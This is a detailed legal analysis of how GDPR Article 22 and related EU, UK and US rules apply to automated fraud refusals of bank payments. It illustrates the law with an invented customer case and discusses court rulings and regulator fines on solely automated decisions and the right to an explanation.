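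The banks' best argument is that their duties conflict. A bank that refuses Anna's payment without good reason breaches its duty to execute it, and a bank that lets a suspicious one through may have to refund it. For an instant transfer, the bank has ten seconds to decide and no chance to ask her. Consumers also have reason to dislike this, because their legitimate payments are the ones that fail.

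Checking every stopped payment instead would not take much staff time. At Anna's bank, the investigator took 19 minutes from opening the alert to closing it. At that rate, the 1,070 payments stopped in a month would take about 340 hours, the work of roughly two full-time employees. The UK rule gives banks time for these checks, while the PSR allows that time only for ordinary transfers.

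## When a payment decision counts as solely automated

Anna's bank refused her payment within a second, and no employee looked at the case until 08:12 the next morning. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts such decisions by giving people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice treats this right as a ban, so a data protection authority can act even if no customer complains.

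A bank can work out its position by answering five questions in order.

| Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Did the bank, or a firm that supplies it, take a decision about a person? | Article 22 does not apply |
| Was the decision solely automated? | Article 22 does not apply |
| Does it have legal or similarly significant effects? | Article 22 does not apply |
| Is it necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on explicit consent? | The decision is unlawful |
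| Are the required safeguards in place? | The decision is unlawful |

Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply when a bank refuses a company's payment, because the GDPR protects only people. The leading rulings on Article 22 concern loans and ride-hailing drivers, so banks have to apply them to payments by analogy.

### When a score is itself a decision

On 7 December 2023, in a case about the German credit information agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice rejected the argument that an agency makes no decision when it only calculates a score. A bank might make a similar argument about its own model. In the SCHUFA case, a lender had refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after receiving negative information from the agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. It told her the score and outlined its method, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets and said that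 its customers made the actual decisions.

The court held that calculating such a score is already an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The judges also worried that counting only the lender's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring to OQ, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

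Before this ruling, firms commonly assumed that Article 22 did not apply if an employee took the last step, according to Noguera's *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21*. A bank employee took that step in OQ's case. Noguera expects the ruling to affect other sectors that rely heavily on automated scores, such as insurance and housing.

In *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, data protection lawyers Boardman and Lölfing consider such predictions overstated. They question the court's premise because, in their experience, credit agencies usually tell lenders in their contracts not to rely on the score alone. If lenders give real weight to other factors, the score is not a decision. This limits the ruling, but it doesn't help an agency whose customers ignore the contract, because the court relied on a finding about how lenders behaved.

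### Fraud scores from a vendor or card network

Many banks buy fraud scores from outside suppliers. Suppose a card network sends Anna's bank a score from 0 to 999 with every card payment, and 5,000 payments a month score 900 or more. Whether the network has itself taken a decision depends on how the bank uses the scores.

| What the bank does with a score of 900 or more | Payments it refuses | Is the network's score a decision? |
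|---|---|---|
| Refuses the payment automatically | 5,000 | Probably yes |
| Feeds the score into its own model with thirty other inputs | 1,900 | Probably not |
| Shows the score to investigators, who nearly always follow it | 4,850 | Probably yes |

The court set no percentage, so the cases between these are uncertain. The bank should log each purchased score with the outcome, because these records are the best evidence of how strongly the bank draws on the score.

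A network whose score counts as a decision needs its own exception and may struggle to find one. It usually has no contract with Anna and has never asked for her consent. The law that requires monitoring applies to payment service providers, and a score vendor often isn't one. The network could argue that its score is necessary for Anna's contract with her bank. Article 22 refers to a contract with "a data controller", meaning a firm that determines why and how to use personal data, and doesn't say that this must be the firm that decides. Boardman and Lölfing make a similar argument for lenders and credit agencies, but the Court of Justice has not ruled on it.

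If the vendor is only a processor, meaning it handles data on the bank's instructions, the bank is responsible for the score as if it had calculated it. A vendor that pools data from many banks and designs its own scoring looks more like SCHUFA. In both cases, the bank needs a contractual right to learn what drove a score, or it will be unable to explain its refusals.

### When human review is only a token

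If a person takes the decision, Article 22 does not apply, so firms have an incentive to add a person who changes nothing. The EU data protection authorities' guidelines are meant to prevent this. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch commentary on the right to an explanation, summarises their requirements that human involvement be more than symbolic and that the reviewer have the authority and competence to change the decision. Under the guidelines, reviewers should also consider all the relevant data, and firms should record how much human involvement there is and at what stage.

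The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this standard on 4 April 2023 to four Uber drivers whose accounts the company had closed for alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber said that its software checked for fraud using dozens of rules and that two employees on its risk team then made the final decision. Its protocols required them to consider other facts as well as the software's signal.

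The court found that the decisions about three of the drivers were solely automated. Uber had not explained how the employees influenced the outcome, and there was no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers before closing their accounts. The court found it plausible that a person had really been involved in the remaining driver's case, because Uber had interviewed that driver beforehand.

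WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case, adds that the court had no example of the risk team talking to a driver and then basing a decision on the conversation, and no figures on such cases. The court thought the team's work might be only a symbolic act. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, an entry in an EU agency's database, describes this as a rejection of Uber's reliance on a "human in the loop". In October 2023, an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay the dismissed drivers 584,000 euros in penalties for a lack of transparency, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023).

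On the same day in April, the court also ruled on Ola, another ride-hailing company, and treated its fraud probability scores for drivers as automated decisions. The ruling came eight months before the SCHUFA judgment and concerned a kind of score much closer to the one Anna's bank uses.

These rulings suggest that a bank needs evidence from individual cases, since Uber had a written protocol and still lost. Anna's record would be fairly strong evidence, because investigator 4417 phoned her, spent 19 minutes on the case and reversed the outcome with a written reason. If the investigator had clicked "confirm refusal" after eight seconds without opening her account history, the record would have been much like the one Uber relied on.

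The share of cases in which reviewers overrule the system is also useful evidence, although it can mislead. In the invented month, investigators would release about fourteen of every fifteen stopped payments, so the score clearly does not determine the outcome. OCBC's 89% confirmation rate for mule alerts is harder to interpret, because the alerts may have been good or the analysts may have deferred to them. A bank can test for deference by occasionally giving investigators cases whose true outcome it already knows, with a misleading score attached, and counting how often they notice.

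The 2025 draft guidance from the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, sets a similar standard. Reviewers must have real authority to overrule the algorithm and must use that authority when the case calls for it, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

### The 825 million euro fine

The same authority later fined Uber 824,990,000 euros for automated decisions about drivers in Europe between 2018 and 2022. Sterling dates the decision to 17 August 2026 in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The authority announced it on 21 August, and the European Data Protection Board published *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* on 8 October.

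The finding was based on a "complete absence of human intervention", according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). CNIL, the French authority, received the original complaint from more than 170 drivers and worked on the case with its Dutch counterpart. Uber's systems temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking detours to raise fares or accepting trips they did not intend to complete. The systems also blocked drivers with low customer ratings, in some cases permanently. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these automatic decisions.

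Uber disputes part of this. It told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that a person always reviewed a case before a permanent block, and that it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. It has appealed, and no court has yet ruled on the fine. The fine is about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 worldwide turnover, a little under half of the legal maximum.

Because the authority found no review at all, the 2023 judgment is a better guide than the fine to how thorough a review must be. The fine is more useful on timing, because the authority treated a temporary block as a decision in its own right, although Uber says that people reviewed cases before any permanent block. By the same reasoning, a bank that automatically freezes an account on Friday night makes a solely automated decision then, even if a person reviews it on Monday.

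### A coffee, a transfer and a salary account

A refusal made without human involvement falls outside Article 22 if its effects are minor. Under the EU guidelines, the relevant factors are whether the decision can significantly affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, whether its impact lasts, and whether it excludes or discriminates against the person.

If a bank's system declines a card payment of 3.80 euros for a coffee, Article 22 almost certainly does not apply, because the customer can pay in cash or do without and the effect is over in minutes. It might apply if the system declined the same customer's card forty times in a month, since small decisions can add up. The Amsterdam court treated even the automatic assignment of rides to drivers as a covered decision. In a 2026 collective claim, Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*,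 a foundation argues that Uber breaches Article 22 whenever its software sets the pay for a ride or offers a ride to a driver. A bank that counts declines per customer could see when someone's card has become practically unusable.

If the system freezes an account just after the customer's salary arrives, the rent payment fails, the card stops working, and the customer may have no other money. This is a significant effect on any reading, similar to that on the Uber drivers, who lost their income through the app while Uber blocked them. Uber's argument that its blocks were usually short did not persuade the Dutch authority. A bank can reduce the effect by blocking only large transfers to new payees and still allowing direct debits and everyday card payments.

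Anna's transfer falls between these cases. She kept her 4,800 euros and sent them again the next morning, which suggests a minor inconvenience. But if the money was a deposit on a flat, due to the landlord by midnight, she would have lost the flat. The bank's model used the amount and the payee but not the purpose of the transfer, so the bank could not tell how serious the delay was.

A customer could argue that every refused payment has legal effects, because the bank declines to do something it owes her under the contract. That would bring even a refused coffee purchase within Article 22. The bank could reply that her rights are unchanged because she can place the order again at once, whereas the guidelines' examples of legal effects include the cancellation of a contract and the loss of a social benefit. This reply is more convincing for a single refusal than for a frozen account, where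 a new order would fail too.

It is unsettled which automatic refusals Article 22 covers, so the cautious course is to treat every automatic refusal of a sizeable transfer as covered. This adds little work, because the bank refuses so few of them. Approved payments are far more numerous, but they hardly raise the problem that Article 22 addresses, because the bank is only carrying out the customer's order.

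### Contract, consent or law

If Article 22 applies, the bank needs one of three exceptions. Explicit consent is the weakest because it must be freely given, and a customer who would lose the account by refusing does not consent freely. A thief with access to Anna's account could also withdraw her consent before making a transfer.

The contract exception requires the automated decision to be necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the customer. Anna's bank promises to execute instant transfers within ten seconds and to keep her money safe, and it can only do both if a machine does the checking. The contract covers the whole account, and the bank could not safely offer instant transfers without a power to refuse some of them. This is the better answer to the objection that refusing a payment is the opposite of performing the contract.

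Necessity is harder to show for ordinary transfers. The bank has until the end of the next business day to decide, so a person can review the payments the machine stops. Under the guidelines, volume can sometimes make human review impossible, and nobody could review a million payments a month. But the machine can release the great majority, and reviewing the 1,070 it stops takes about 340 hours. A court may well find the automated refusal unnecessary.

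The remaining exception covers decisions that EU or national law authorises, if that law also sets suitable safeguards. Recital 71 of the GDPR gives fraud monitoring and prevention as an example. Current payments law gives limited support for relying on this exception, because the technical standard on authentication requires banks to monitor payments but does not expressly require them to refuse any.

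The PSR would require banks to suspend suspicious payments, and they would have only ten seconds to decide on an instant transfer. This would considerably strengthen the argument that the GDPR allows such decisions to be fully automated, because it would be odd for one law to require a decision that only a machine can make in time and for another to ban it.

Whichever exception applies, Article 22 has an extra rule for sensitive data, such as information on health or religion. An automated decision may use such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and only with suitable safeguards. If Anna's model used the type of payee as an input, a first payment to a cancer clinic could raise her score and trigger this rule. The PSR permits processing of sensitive data where necessary, which may meet the requirement for a law, but the simplest solution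 is to remove the input.

### Does payments law supply the safeguards?

Article 22 lists minimum safeguards only for automated decisions that rely on contract or consent. In SCHUFA, the court held that a law authorising automated decisions under the legal exception must also provide them, along with sound statistical methods and measures to reduce errors and prevent discrimination.

| Safeguard | What the PSR's April text provides for ordinary transfers | What it provides for instant transfers |
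|---|---|---|
| The customer can obtain human intervention | The payer can reach the bank at any time during the suspension | A recital calls for suitable safeguards |
| The customer can give their view | Yes, before the bank decides | Only after the refusal |
| The customer can challenge the decision | Yes, through a correction procedure | Yes, through a correction procedure |
| Errors are kept low | An unusual payment is not suspicious for that reason alone | The same |

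The gap is in the last column of the first row. A recital can help interpret a law but cannot create a duty that the articles leave out. A customer could therefore argue that the PSR authorises automatic refusals of instant transfers without providing a right to human intervention, so the exception does not apply.

The court said that if the German provision on credit scores were incompatible with EU law, SCHUFA would have no legal basis and would automatically be in breach of the ban. But the PSR would be an EU regulation of the same rank as the GDPR, and judges would be reluctant to hold banks in breach of the GDPR for obeying the PSR. They would more probably read the correction procedure as including access to a person.

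A bank can protect itself by offering that access anyway. If it instead has a chatbot handle the correction procedure by rerunning the same model on the same inputs, the customer would have a strong case under either reading.

### Ten seconds, and the morning after

Staff cannot meaningfully review an instant transfer before the deadline. Even the analysts who judged shop orders took about a minute per case, and Anna's investigator took 19 minutes. Hiring more people would not help much. The 1,070 stopped payments amount to only one or two an hour, so a single night employee could see each one immediately, but would have only a few seconds to do little more than approve the automated decision. The Amsterdam court's approach suggests that such approval would not count as meaningful human review.

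The bank should therefore accept that its instant refusals are solely automated and focus on the review that follows. The wording of Article 22 supports this, because the customer's right to obtain human intervention and contest the decision presupposes that a decision already exists. The original refusal remains solely automated even if a person reviews it later, but that review can provide the safeguard that makes the refusal lawful.

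For that, the review must be able to correct a wrong refusal. Anna's second attempt went through only because the late hour no longer counted against it. If she had called a night line and tried again at 23:55, all four factors would still have applied and the model would have refused her again. The investigator needs a way to exempt the repeated order from the model's threshold, and the audit trail should record who used it and why. Fraudsters will try to talk staff into granting the exemption, so the investigator must first verify that the caller is Anna.

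The speed of human review also matters. A review the next morning is probably enough for most refused transfers, since the money is still in the account. It is much less adequate for a customer whose frozen account holds all their money, and hardly adequate for anyone whose payment was due that night. The GDPR generally gives firms a month to answer requests made under it, but human intervention that took a month would be useless for a refused payment.

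The bank also has to decide whether to review every refusal or only those that customers contest. Article 22 requires only the second. Reviewing every refusal protects customers who don't know their rights. Survey research by the Dutch authority, reported by PPC Land, found that nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know they could ask for human intervention. By reviewing every refusal, the bank also learns which ones were wrong, which it needs to know to improve the model.

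### The reform of Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its "Digital Omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws. According to PPC Land, the proposal would replace the individual right with a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. It would also state that a firm may fully automate a decision even if a person could have made it.

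Changing the right to a list of conditions would make little difference to banks, because the Court of Justice already treats the right as a ban with exceptions. The added statement would matter more because it would answer the objection that automatically refusing an ordinary transfer is unnecessary when staff could review all 1,070 cases. A bank could then rely on the contract exception for ordinary as well as instant transfers.

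The Council of the EU appears to have dropped the proposed changes to the structure of Article 22 from its first draft, according to the *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations. That draft is probably the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a revised text that the Council's presidency circulated on 20 February 2026.

The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they kept the current definition of personal data and added safeguards for using sensitive data to train AI models, but she does not mention Article 22. The deletion has probably survived, but a firm that depends on it should check the mandate (document ST 14756/26).

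Parliament had not agreed its position when White reported on 22 October, and negotiations between the institutions cannot begin until it does. Article 22 therefore still applies in its original wording, and banks should not build systems around the Commission's proposal.

### The UK now permits most automated decisions

The United Kingdom has gone further than the Commission proposed. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since 5 February 2026. A firm no longer needs one of the three exceptions to make significant decisions solely by machine, provided that it has an ordinary legal basis for using the data and puts safeguards in place. The old restrictions largely remain for decisions that use sensitive data.

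Under the new rules, a decision is solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in making it. To judge this, a firm must consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision through profiling, the automated evaluation of a person. The government can specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count as meaningful and which effects count as significant.

The safeguards resemble those in the EU. The firm must tell people about significant automated decisions it has made about them and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the decisions. The safeguards apply to every significant automated decision, including one that another law requires, so a British bank, unlike an EU one, does not need to determine whether the payments law itself contains them.

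The same Act created a list of "recognised legitimate interests", purposes for which a firm may use personal data without weighing its interests against the customer's. Preventing crime is on the list, but a firm may not take a significant decision solely by machine if it relies even partly on this basis. A British bank that refuses payments automatically must therefore use another basis, such as ordinary legitimate interests, which do require that weighing. A bank that switched its fraud monitoring to the new basis to save paperwork could make its automatic refusals unlawful.

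The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) announced in June 2025 that it would update its guidance on automated decisions and prepare a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making. Its earlier AI guidance follows the same standard as the EU's, under which reviewers must weigh the system's recommendation, consider other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to depart from it. The ICO also warns there about automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily. Firms should check which version is current, because the older text explains rules that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has replaced.

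If a British bank uses its power to delay a payment, a person can make the final decision, but the hold itself may still have been automated. Whether an overnight delay is significant enough to trigger the safeguards depends on the same facts as in the EU.

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22. According to PPC Land, the proposed SECURE Data Act would let people opt out of profiling that drives decisions on healthcare, housing or employment. PPC Land does not list payments among these decisions.

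## What a person can demand to be told

If the refusal of Anna's payment counts as a solely automated decision, Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR entitle her to "meaningful information about the logic involved", in addition to the refusal notice that payments law requires. Lawyers argued for years about whether the phrase means a description of the system or an explanation of the individual decision.

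### Articles 13 to 15

The phrase appears in three articles, which apply at different times.

| Article | When it applies | Example at Anna's bank |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | The bank collects data from the customer | The privacy notice Anna receives when she opens her account |
| 14 | The bank gets data elsewhere or generates it | A notice that the bank buys fraud scores from a card network |
| 15 | The customer asks | An answer about the payment of 10 November |

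Under each article, the bank must disclose that it makes automated decisions, explain the logic behind them, and describe their significance and expected consequences for the customer. Article 12 requires the bank to do this in concise, plain language.

Article 15 also lets any customer see their personal data, whether or not a machine has decided anything. For Anna, this covers the inputs and the score of 0.802. It probably doesn't cover the weight of 1.9 for a new device, which the model learned from other people's payments. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court ruled on 11 June 2026 that a credit score is personal data but that the general economic statistics behind it are not, according to PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules*. The court did not decide whether a firm must disclose such statistics when it explains the logic.

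In another ruling that day, the same court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), limited who can demand an explanation of the logic. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in 2019, and a lower court had found him entitled to an explanation because such a score could lead to a refusal. The higher court required a finding that someone had made a specific automated decision about him with legal or similarly significant effects. Under this ruling, a customer whose payment scored 0.79 and went through can demand the score but not an explanation. Articles 13 to 15 require information about the logic "at least in those cases" covered by Article 22, so courts elsewhere could read them more broadly.

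### The dispute over a right to an explanation

In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the GDPR would create a right to an explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that it created no such right for individual decisions.

They argued first that a recital cannot create a duty by itself. Recital 71 mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached", but the legislators left those words out of Article 22. They also argued that under Articles 13 and 14 a firm can only describe how its system works in general, because those articles apply when it collects or obtains data, usually before it has decided anything. Article 15 uses the same words, so they argued it should mean the same thing. On this reading, Anna could learn that the bank looks at payees, phones, amounts and times, but not which of them stopped her payment.

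Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered in the same year that information is meaningful only if the person can do something with it. Article 22 lets people contest a decision, but Anna can't contest a refusal if she doesn't know the grounds for it. The timing argument is also weaker for Article 15, because a customer can request information after the decision.

Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued that even if a right to an explanation existed, it would leave individuals to find and fight errors one at a time. They argued that rules on how firms build and check their systems might protect people better.

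### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The Court of Justice of the European Union answered the legal question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman identified as CK a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic. The agency appealed, citing a trade secret, and lost in 2019. It then gave her no more information, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that she already had enough. CK went back to court.

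The agency had told her that it gave certain social and demographic data equal weight, and had sent her a score that showed very good credit standing. Yet the assessment for the phone operator had led to a refusal.

The Vienna court appointed an expert, who listed what the agency should disclose: the data it had used, the formula, the value it gave CK for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the answer. For Anna's bank, such a list would cover about twelve million payments.

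The Court of Justice did not adopt this list, but it held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the system works and the result in their case. Like Selbst and Powles, it reasoned mainly from purpose. Someone who doesn't understand the reasons for a decision can't effectively comment on it or contest it. The court also used recital 71 to interpret Article 15, which answers the objection that a recital can't create a duty. *Opinion of Advocate General Richard de la Tour* (2024), written to advise the court, had reached the same conclusion.

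Even if its system is complicated, the firm must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" in a way that lets the person understand which of their data the system used. Sending a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. For profiling such as CK's, the court suggested that a firm could give a counterfactual explanation, which describes how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

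A firm that computes reasons after the fact can fail to explain the procedure it "actually applied", for example if a language model exaggerates a factor tenfold or a program explains last month's version of the model. The agency also had to explain why the assessment it used for the phone operator differed from the result it sent CK.

The judgment settled that the right exists for decisions covered by Article 22. The court left it to the Vienna judges to assess whether a counterfactual is always enough on its own. It did not give an equivalent right to people whose case an employee really decided. Edwards and Veale's doubt also remains, since CK's dispute over a 10-euro contract had lasted more than five years by then. British courts may take the judgment into account but are not bound by it.

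### Three answers to Anna

Suppose that Anna asks her bank that night why it refused her payment, and that the refusal falls under Article 22. The bank could send her the formula:

> Your score was 1/(1 + e^(−z)) = 0.802, where z = −6.0 + 2.4 (new payee) + 1.9 (new device) + 2.1 (large amount) + 1.0 (night). We refuse payments that score 0.80 or more.

It could send a vague sentence:

> We refused your payment for security reasons. Our system uses many factors, such as the amount, the payee and your device, and each can raise the risk, lower it or have no effect.

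Or it could send a specific account:

> At 23:40 on 10 November, our computer system refused your transfer of 4,800 euros. No employee took part in the decision. The system adds up points for warning signs learned from past payments, and refuses a payment when the total is too high. Your payment resembled cases in which a thief has taken over a customer's account. Four facts led to this result, starting with the one that counted most: you had never paid this person before, the amount was more than ten times your usual transfer of 412 euros, we did not recognise your phone, and it was late at night. We would have made the payment if you had sent it earlier in the evening, or if you had paid this person before. The money is still in your account, and you can still make other payments. If any of these facts is wrong, or you disagree with the decision, you can call us at any time and an employee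 will review it.

Only the last of these meets the judgment.

| What Anna must be able to do | Formula | Vague sentence | Specific account |
|---|---|---|---|
| See which of her data the system used | Partly | No | Yes |
| Understand how the data led to the refusal | Only if she knows statistics | No | Yes |
| See what would have changed the result | Only by calculating it | No | Yes |
| Contest the decision | With difficulty | No | Yes |

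The formula is the most complete answer, and a court expert would prefer it. A bank with such a small model could argue that four additions are not the "complex mathematical formula" that the court rejected. But a reader needs to understand exponentials to see how the late hour affected the score, and Anna can't learn from the formula what to say if she disagrees.

The vague sentence applies to every payment the bank has scored. Anna can't tell from it whether the bank has misidentified her phone, so she has nothing to correct. The three reason codes in the bank's record would be better, but they leave out the late hour, the only one of the four facts that had changed when her payment went through the next morning.

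The specific account lists the four facts in order of their weight in the model. Its counterfactuals must hold for the whole decision, so it includes only the two changes that would have satisfied both the model and the handwritten rule.

A thief using Anna's account could learn from this letter to pay earlier in the evening. The bank can reduce that risk by sending only a short notice through the app and giving the full explanation after it has checked her identity. This doesn't stop a gang from opening its own accounts, collecting explanations and working out the model's limits, so the letter leaves out the weights, the threshold, the 23:00 cut-off and the exact limit on the amount.

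### Who weighs a trade secret

A bank that omits these details may have to defend that choice. EU law treats information as a trade secret if it is not generally known, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder takes reasonable steps to protect it. A fraud model's weights probably qualify, since the model loses value if fraudsters know them.

A firm can't use secrecy to justify withholding everything, and it can't decide for itself that secrecy outweighs the customer's right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the court held that a firm must submit the information it wants to protect to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two interests in each case. The same applies when an explanation would reveal other people's data. The court also held that the GDPR rules out a blanket exception like the one in Austrian law, which as a rule denied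 access whenever it would compromise a business secret.

The judgment leaves the practical steps unclear. Read literally, it would require Anna's bank to send its weights to the authority every time it leaves them out of an answer. A narrower reading, supported by the court's reliance on earlier case law about evidence in lawsuits, is that the duty arises only when a customer complains. In a circular to Austrian credit agencies on 11 March 2025, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), asked firms that invoke secrecy against a request to send it the withheld information. It warned that failing to cooperate could lead to a fine.

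A German court has since shown how much a person might be entitled to know, in the case of OQ, whose loan refusal led to the SCHUFA judgment. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, she had applied for 5,000 euros, and SCHUFA had given her a score of 85.96%, which the lender classed as "significantly increased to high risk", although she had no negative entries.

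The Wiesbaden administrative court ruled that SCHUFA must name the data it used, rank the factors by influence and explain how changes to them would alter the score. SCHUFA may keep its formulas and statistical comparison groups secret. It had already announced a new score with twelve published criteria, which made its secrecy argument harder to believe. PPC Land dates the ruling to 19 November 2025 and IHK Saarland, a chamber of commerce, to 19 December. The court gave permission to appeal.

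The letter to Anna follows the same division, giving ranked factors and counterfactuals but no weights. The bank could also argue, as a credit agency can't, that publishing its limits would expose other customers to theft. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* concerned trade secrets and other people's data, so an authority may or may not accept this argument.

### Fines and orders

Authorities have so far punished missing explanations mainly in credit cases. The Berlin data protection commissioner fined a bank 300,000 euros on 31 May 2023, the date given in Digital Policy Alert's *Germany*. The bank's system had rejected an online credit card application from someone with a good credit rating and a high income. When the applicant asked why, the bank described its scoring only in general terms. The commissioner, Meike Kamp, says in IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision-making* that companies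 must give valid and comprehensible reasons for automated decisions.

The Hamburg commissioner (HmbBfDI) fined a financial company 492,000 euros for similar failings, according to its press release *Zwischenbilanz 2025* of 30 September 2025. The company had automatically rejected card applications from several people with good credit. When they asked for reasons, its answers were too general for them to understand the decisions.

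HmbBfDI's *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*, the authority's annual report, divides the duty into two parts. When a firm collects the data, it must explain its system's criteria. On request, it must also say which factors decided the person's case. This division answers Wachter and colleagues' argument from timing, because the same phrase can require a general description at first and a specific one later. The company worked out new wording with the authority that explains refusals while protecting the company's legitimate secrets. The authority reduced the fine considerably for this cooperation, and the company accepted the fine.

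Austria's Datenschutzbehörde (2025) gave the most detailed reasoning in its decision of 25 September 2025 on the credit agency KSV1870 and an energy supplier. A man applied for electricity and gas through an agent. The supplier sent him a welcome email and, within a minute, a refusal based on his credit. KSV1870 had given him a risk score of 403, and the supplier apparently rejected anyone with 400 or more. After he intervened, the agency recalculated his score and it improved.

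KSV1870 had told him which variables it used and that each could have a positive, negative or neutral effect. The authority found that this explained nothing, because no other effect is possible. Telling him that payment problems hurt a credit rating and property improves it was equally unhelpful, since everyone knows that. He could not check the data or argue against the result.

The authority gave both companies four weeks to provide an explanation that met four requirements:

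- It had to show which specific data and which mathematical and statistical principles produced the score.
- It had to show how much each input mattered and how it affected the result.
- It had to describe what the score could mean for entering into, keeping or losing a contract.
- An average person had to be able to understand it and obtain it easily.

The authority also banned KSV1870 from calculating such scores for automated decisions without consent, but only for this complainant. It imposed no fine. The privacy group noyb (2025), which represented him, called the decision a win against unlawful credit scoring. The decision could be appealed to the Federal Administrative Court, and an appeal would suspend it.

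The supplier's own decision was lawful. The supplier received at least 6,000 applications a month, and the authority calculated that spending half an hour reviewing each one would take 3,000 hours, or about 18 full-time employees. It considered this unreasonable and accepted that automation was necessary for the contract. Anna's bank would need only about 340 hours to review its stopped payments, so it could not rely on the same calculation. The supplier still broke the law by not explaining its decision and by leaving automated decisions out of its privacy notice.

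### From credit to payments

The main obstacle to applying these cases to payments is the threshold in Article 22. Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision the article covers, but doesn't mention refused payments. If the refusal of Anna's payment had no significant effect on her, the bank owes her only her data and the reasons required by payments law.

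| Case | What carries over to payments | What may not |
|---|---|---|
| Berlin, 2023 | A bank must give reasons for the individual case on request | A rejected card application has a more lasting effect than one refused payment |
| Hamburg, 2025 | The privacy notice must explain the criteria, and the answer to a request must name the decisive factors | A fraud model may need more secrecy than a credit model |
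| KSV1870, 2025 | A firm that buys a score must explain its own refusal and can't just refer the customer to the vendor | The ban, if payments law authorises the vendor's scoring or the bank needs it for its contract |

The energy supplier had passed on only KSV1870's list of variables. A bank that buys fraud scores can avoid the same mistake only if its contract requires the vendor to supply the decisive factors.

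Customers may also want their data to support refund claims, for example to show that the bank ignored a high score. They currently do not have to give a reason for an access request. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would let firms refuse requests that abuse the right of access for purposes other than data protection. If it becomes law, a bank might call a request made for a refund claim abusive.

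### American adverse-action notices

The United States has no general right to an explanation of automated decisions, but for decades lenders there have had to give reasons when they refuse credit. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that takes "adverse action", such as refusing a loan or closing one customer's credit account, to notify the applicant. For a refused application, the deadline is normally 30 days. The notice must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them.

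The regulation prohibits the kind of vague answer for which the Hamburg authority imposed a fine. A lender may not say only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards. The reasons must be factors the lender actually considered, and the official commentary suggests that listing more than four is unlikely to help. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, or what change would have altered the decision. The applicant learns less than under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* but gets the notice without having to know about any right of access.

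Little of this applies to payments. Under Regulation B, a customer whose credit card is declined at the point of sale generally has no right to reasons, unless the refusal amounts to closing the account or making its terms worse. Anna's transfer from her current account involves no credit, so the regulation would not apply to it.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers more kinds of decision but requires less explanation. A firm that acts against a consumer because of a consumer report, meaning information from a company such as a credit bureau, must name that company and say that the company did not make the decision. The firm must also tell the consumer about the rights to a free copy of the report and to dispute errors. If the firm used a credit score, it must disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it.

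These duties can apply to payments, for example when a shop rejects a cheque because of a report from a cheque-verification company. They do not apply when a bank relies only on its own records of the customer, as Anna's bank did. Whether a vendor's fraud score counts as a consumer report depends on the data and how firms use it, and vendors have good reason to say it does not.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees both laws, told lenders in Circular 2022-03 that using a complex algorithm did not excuse them from giving specific reasons. Circular 2023-03 added that they could not tick the nearest reason on the sample form if it was not the real one.

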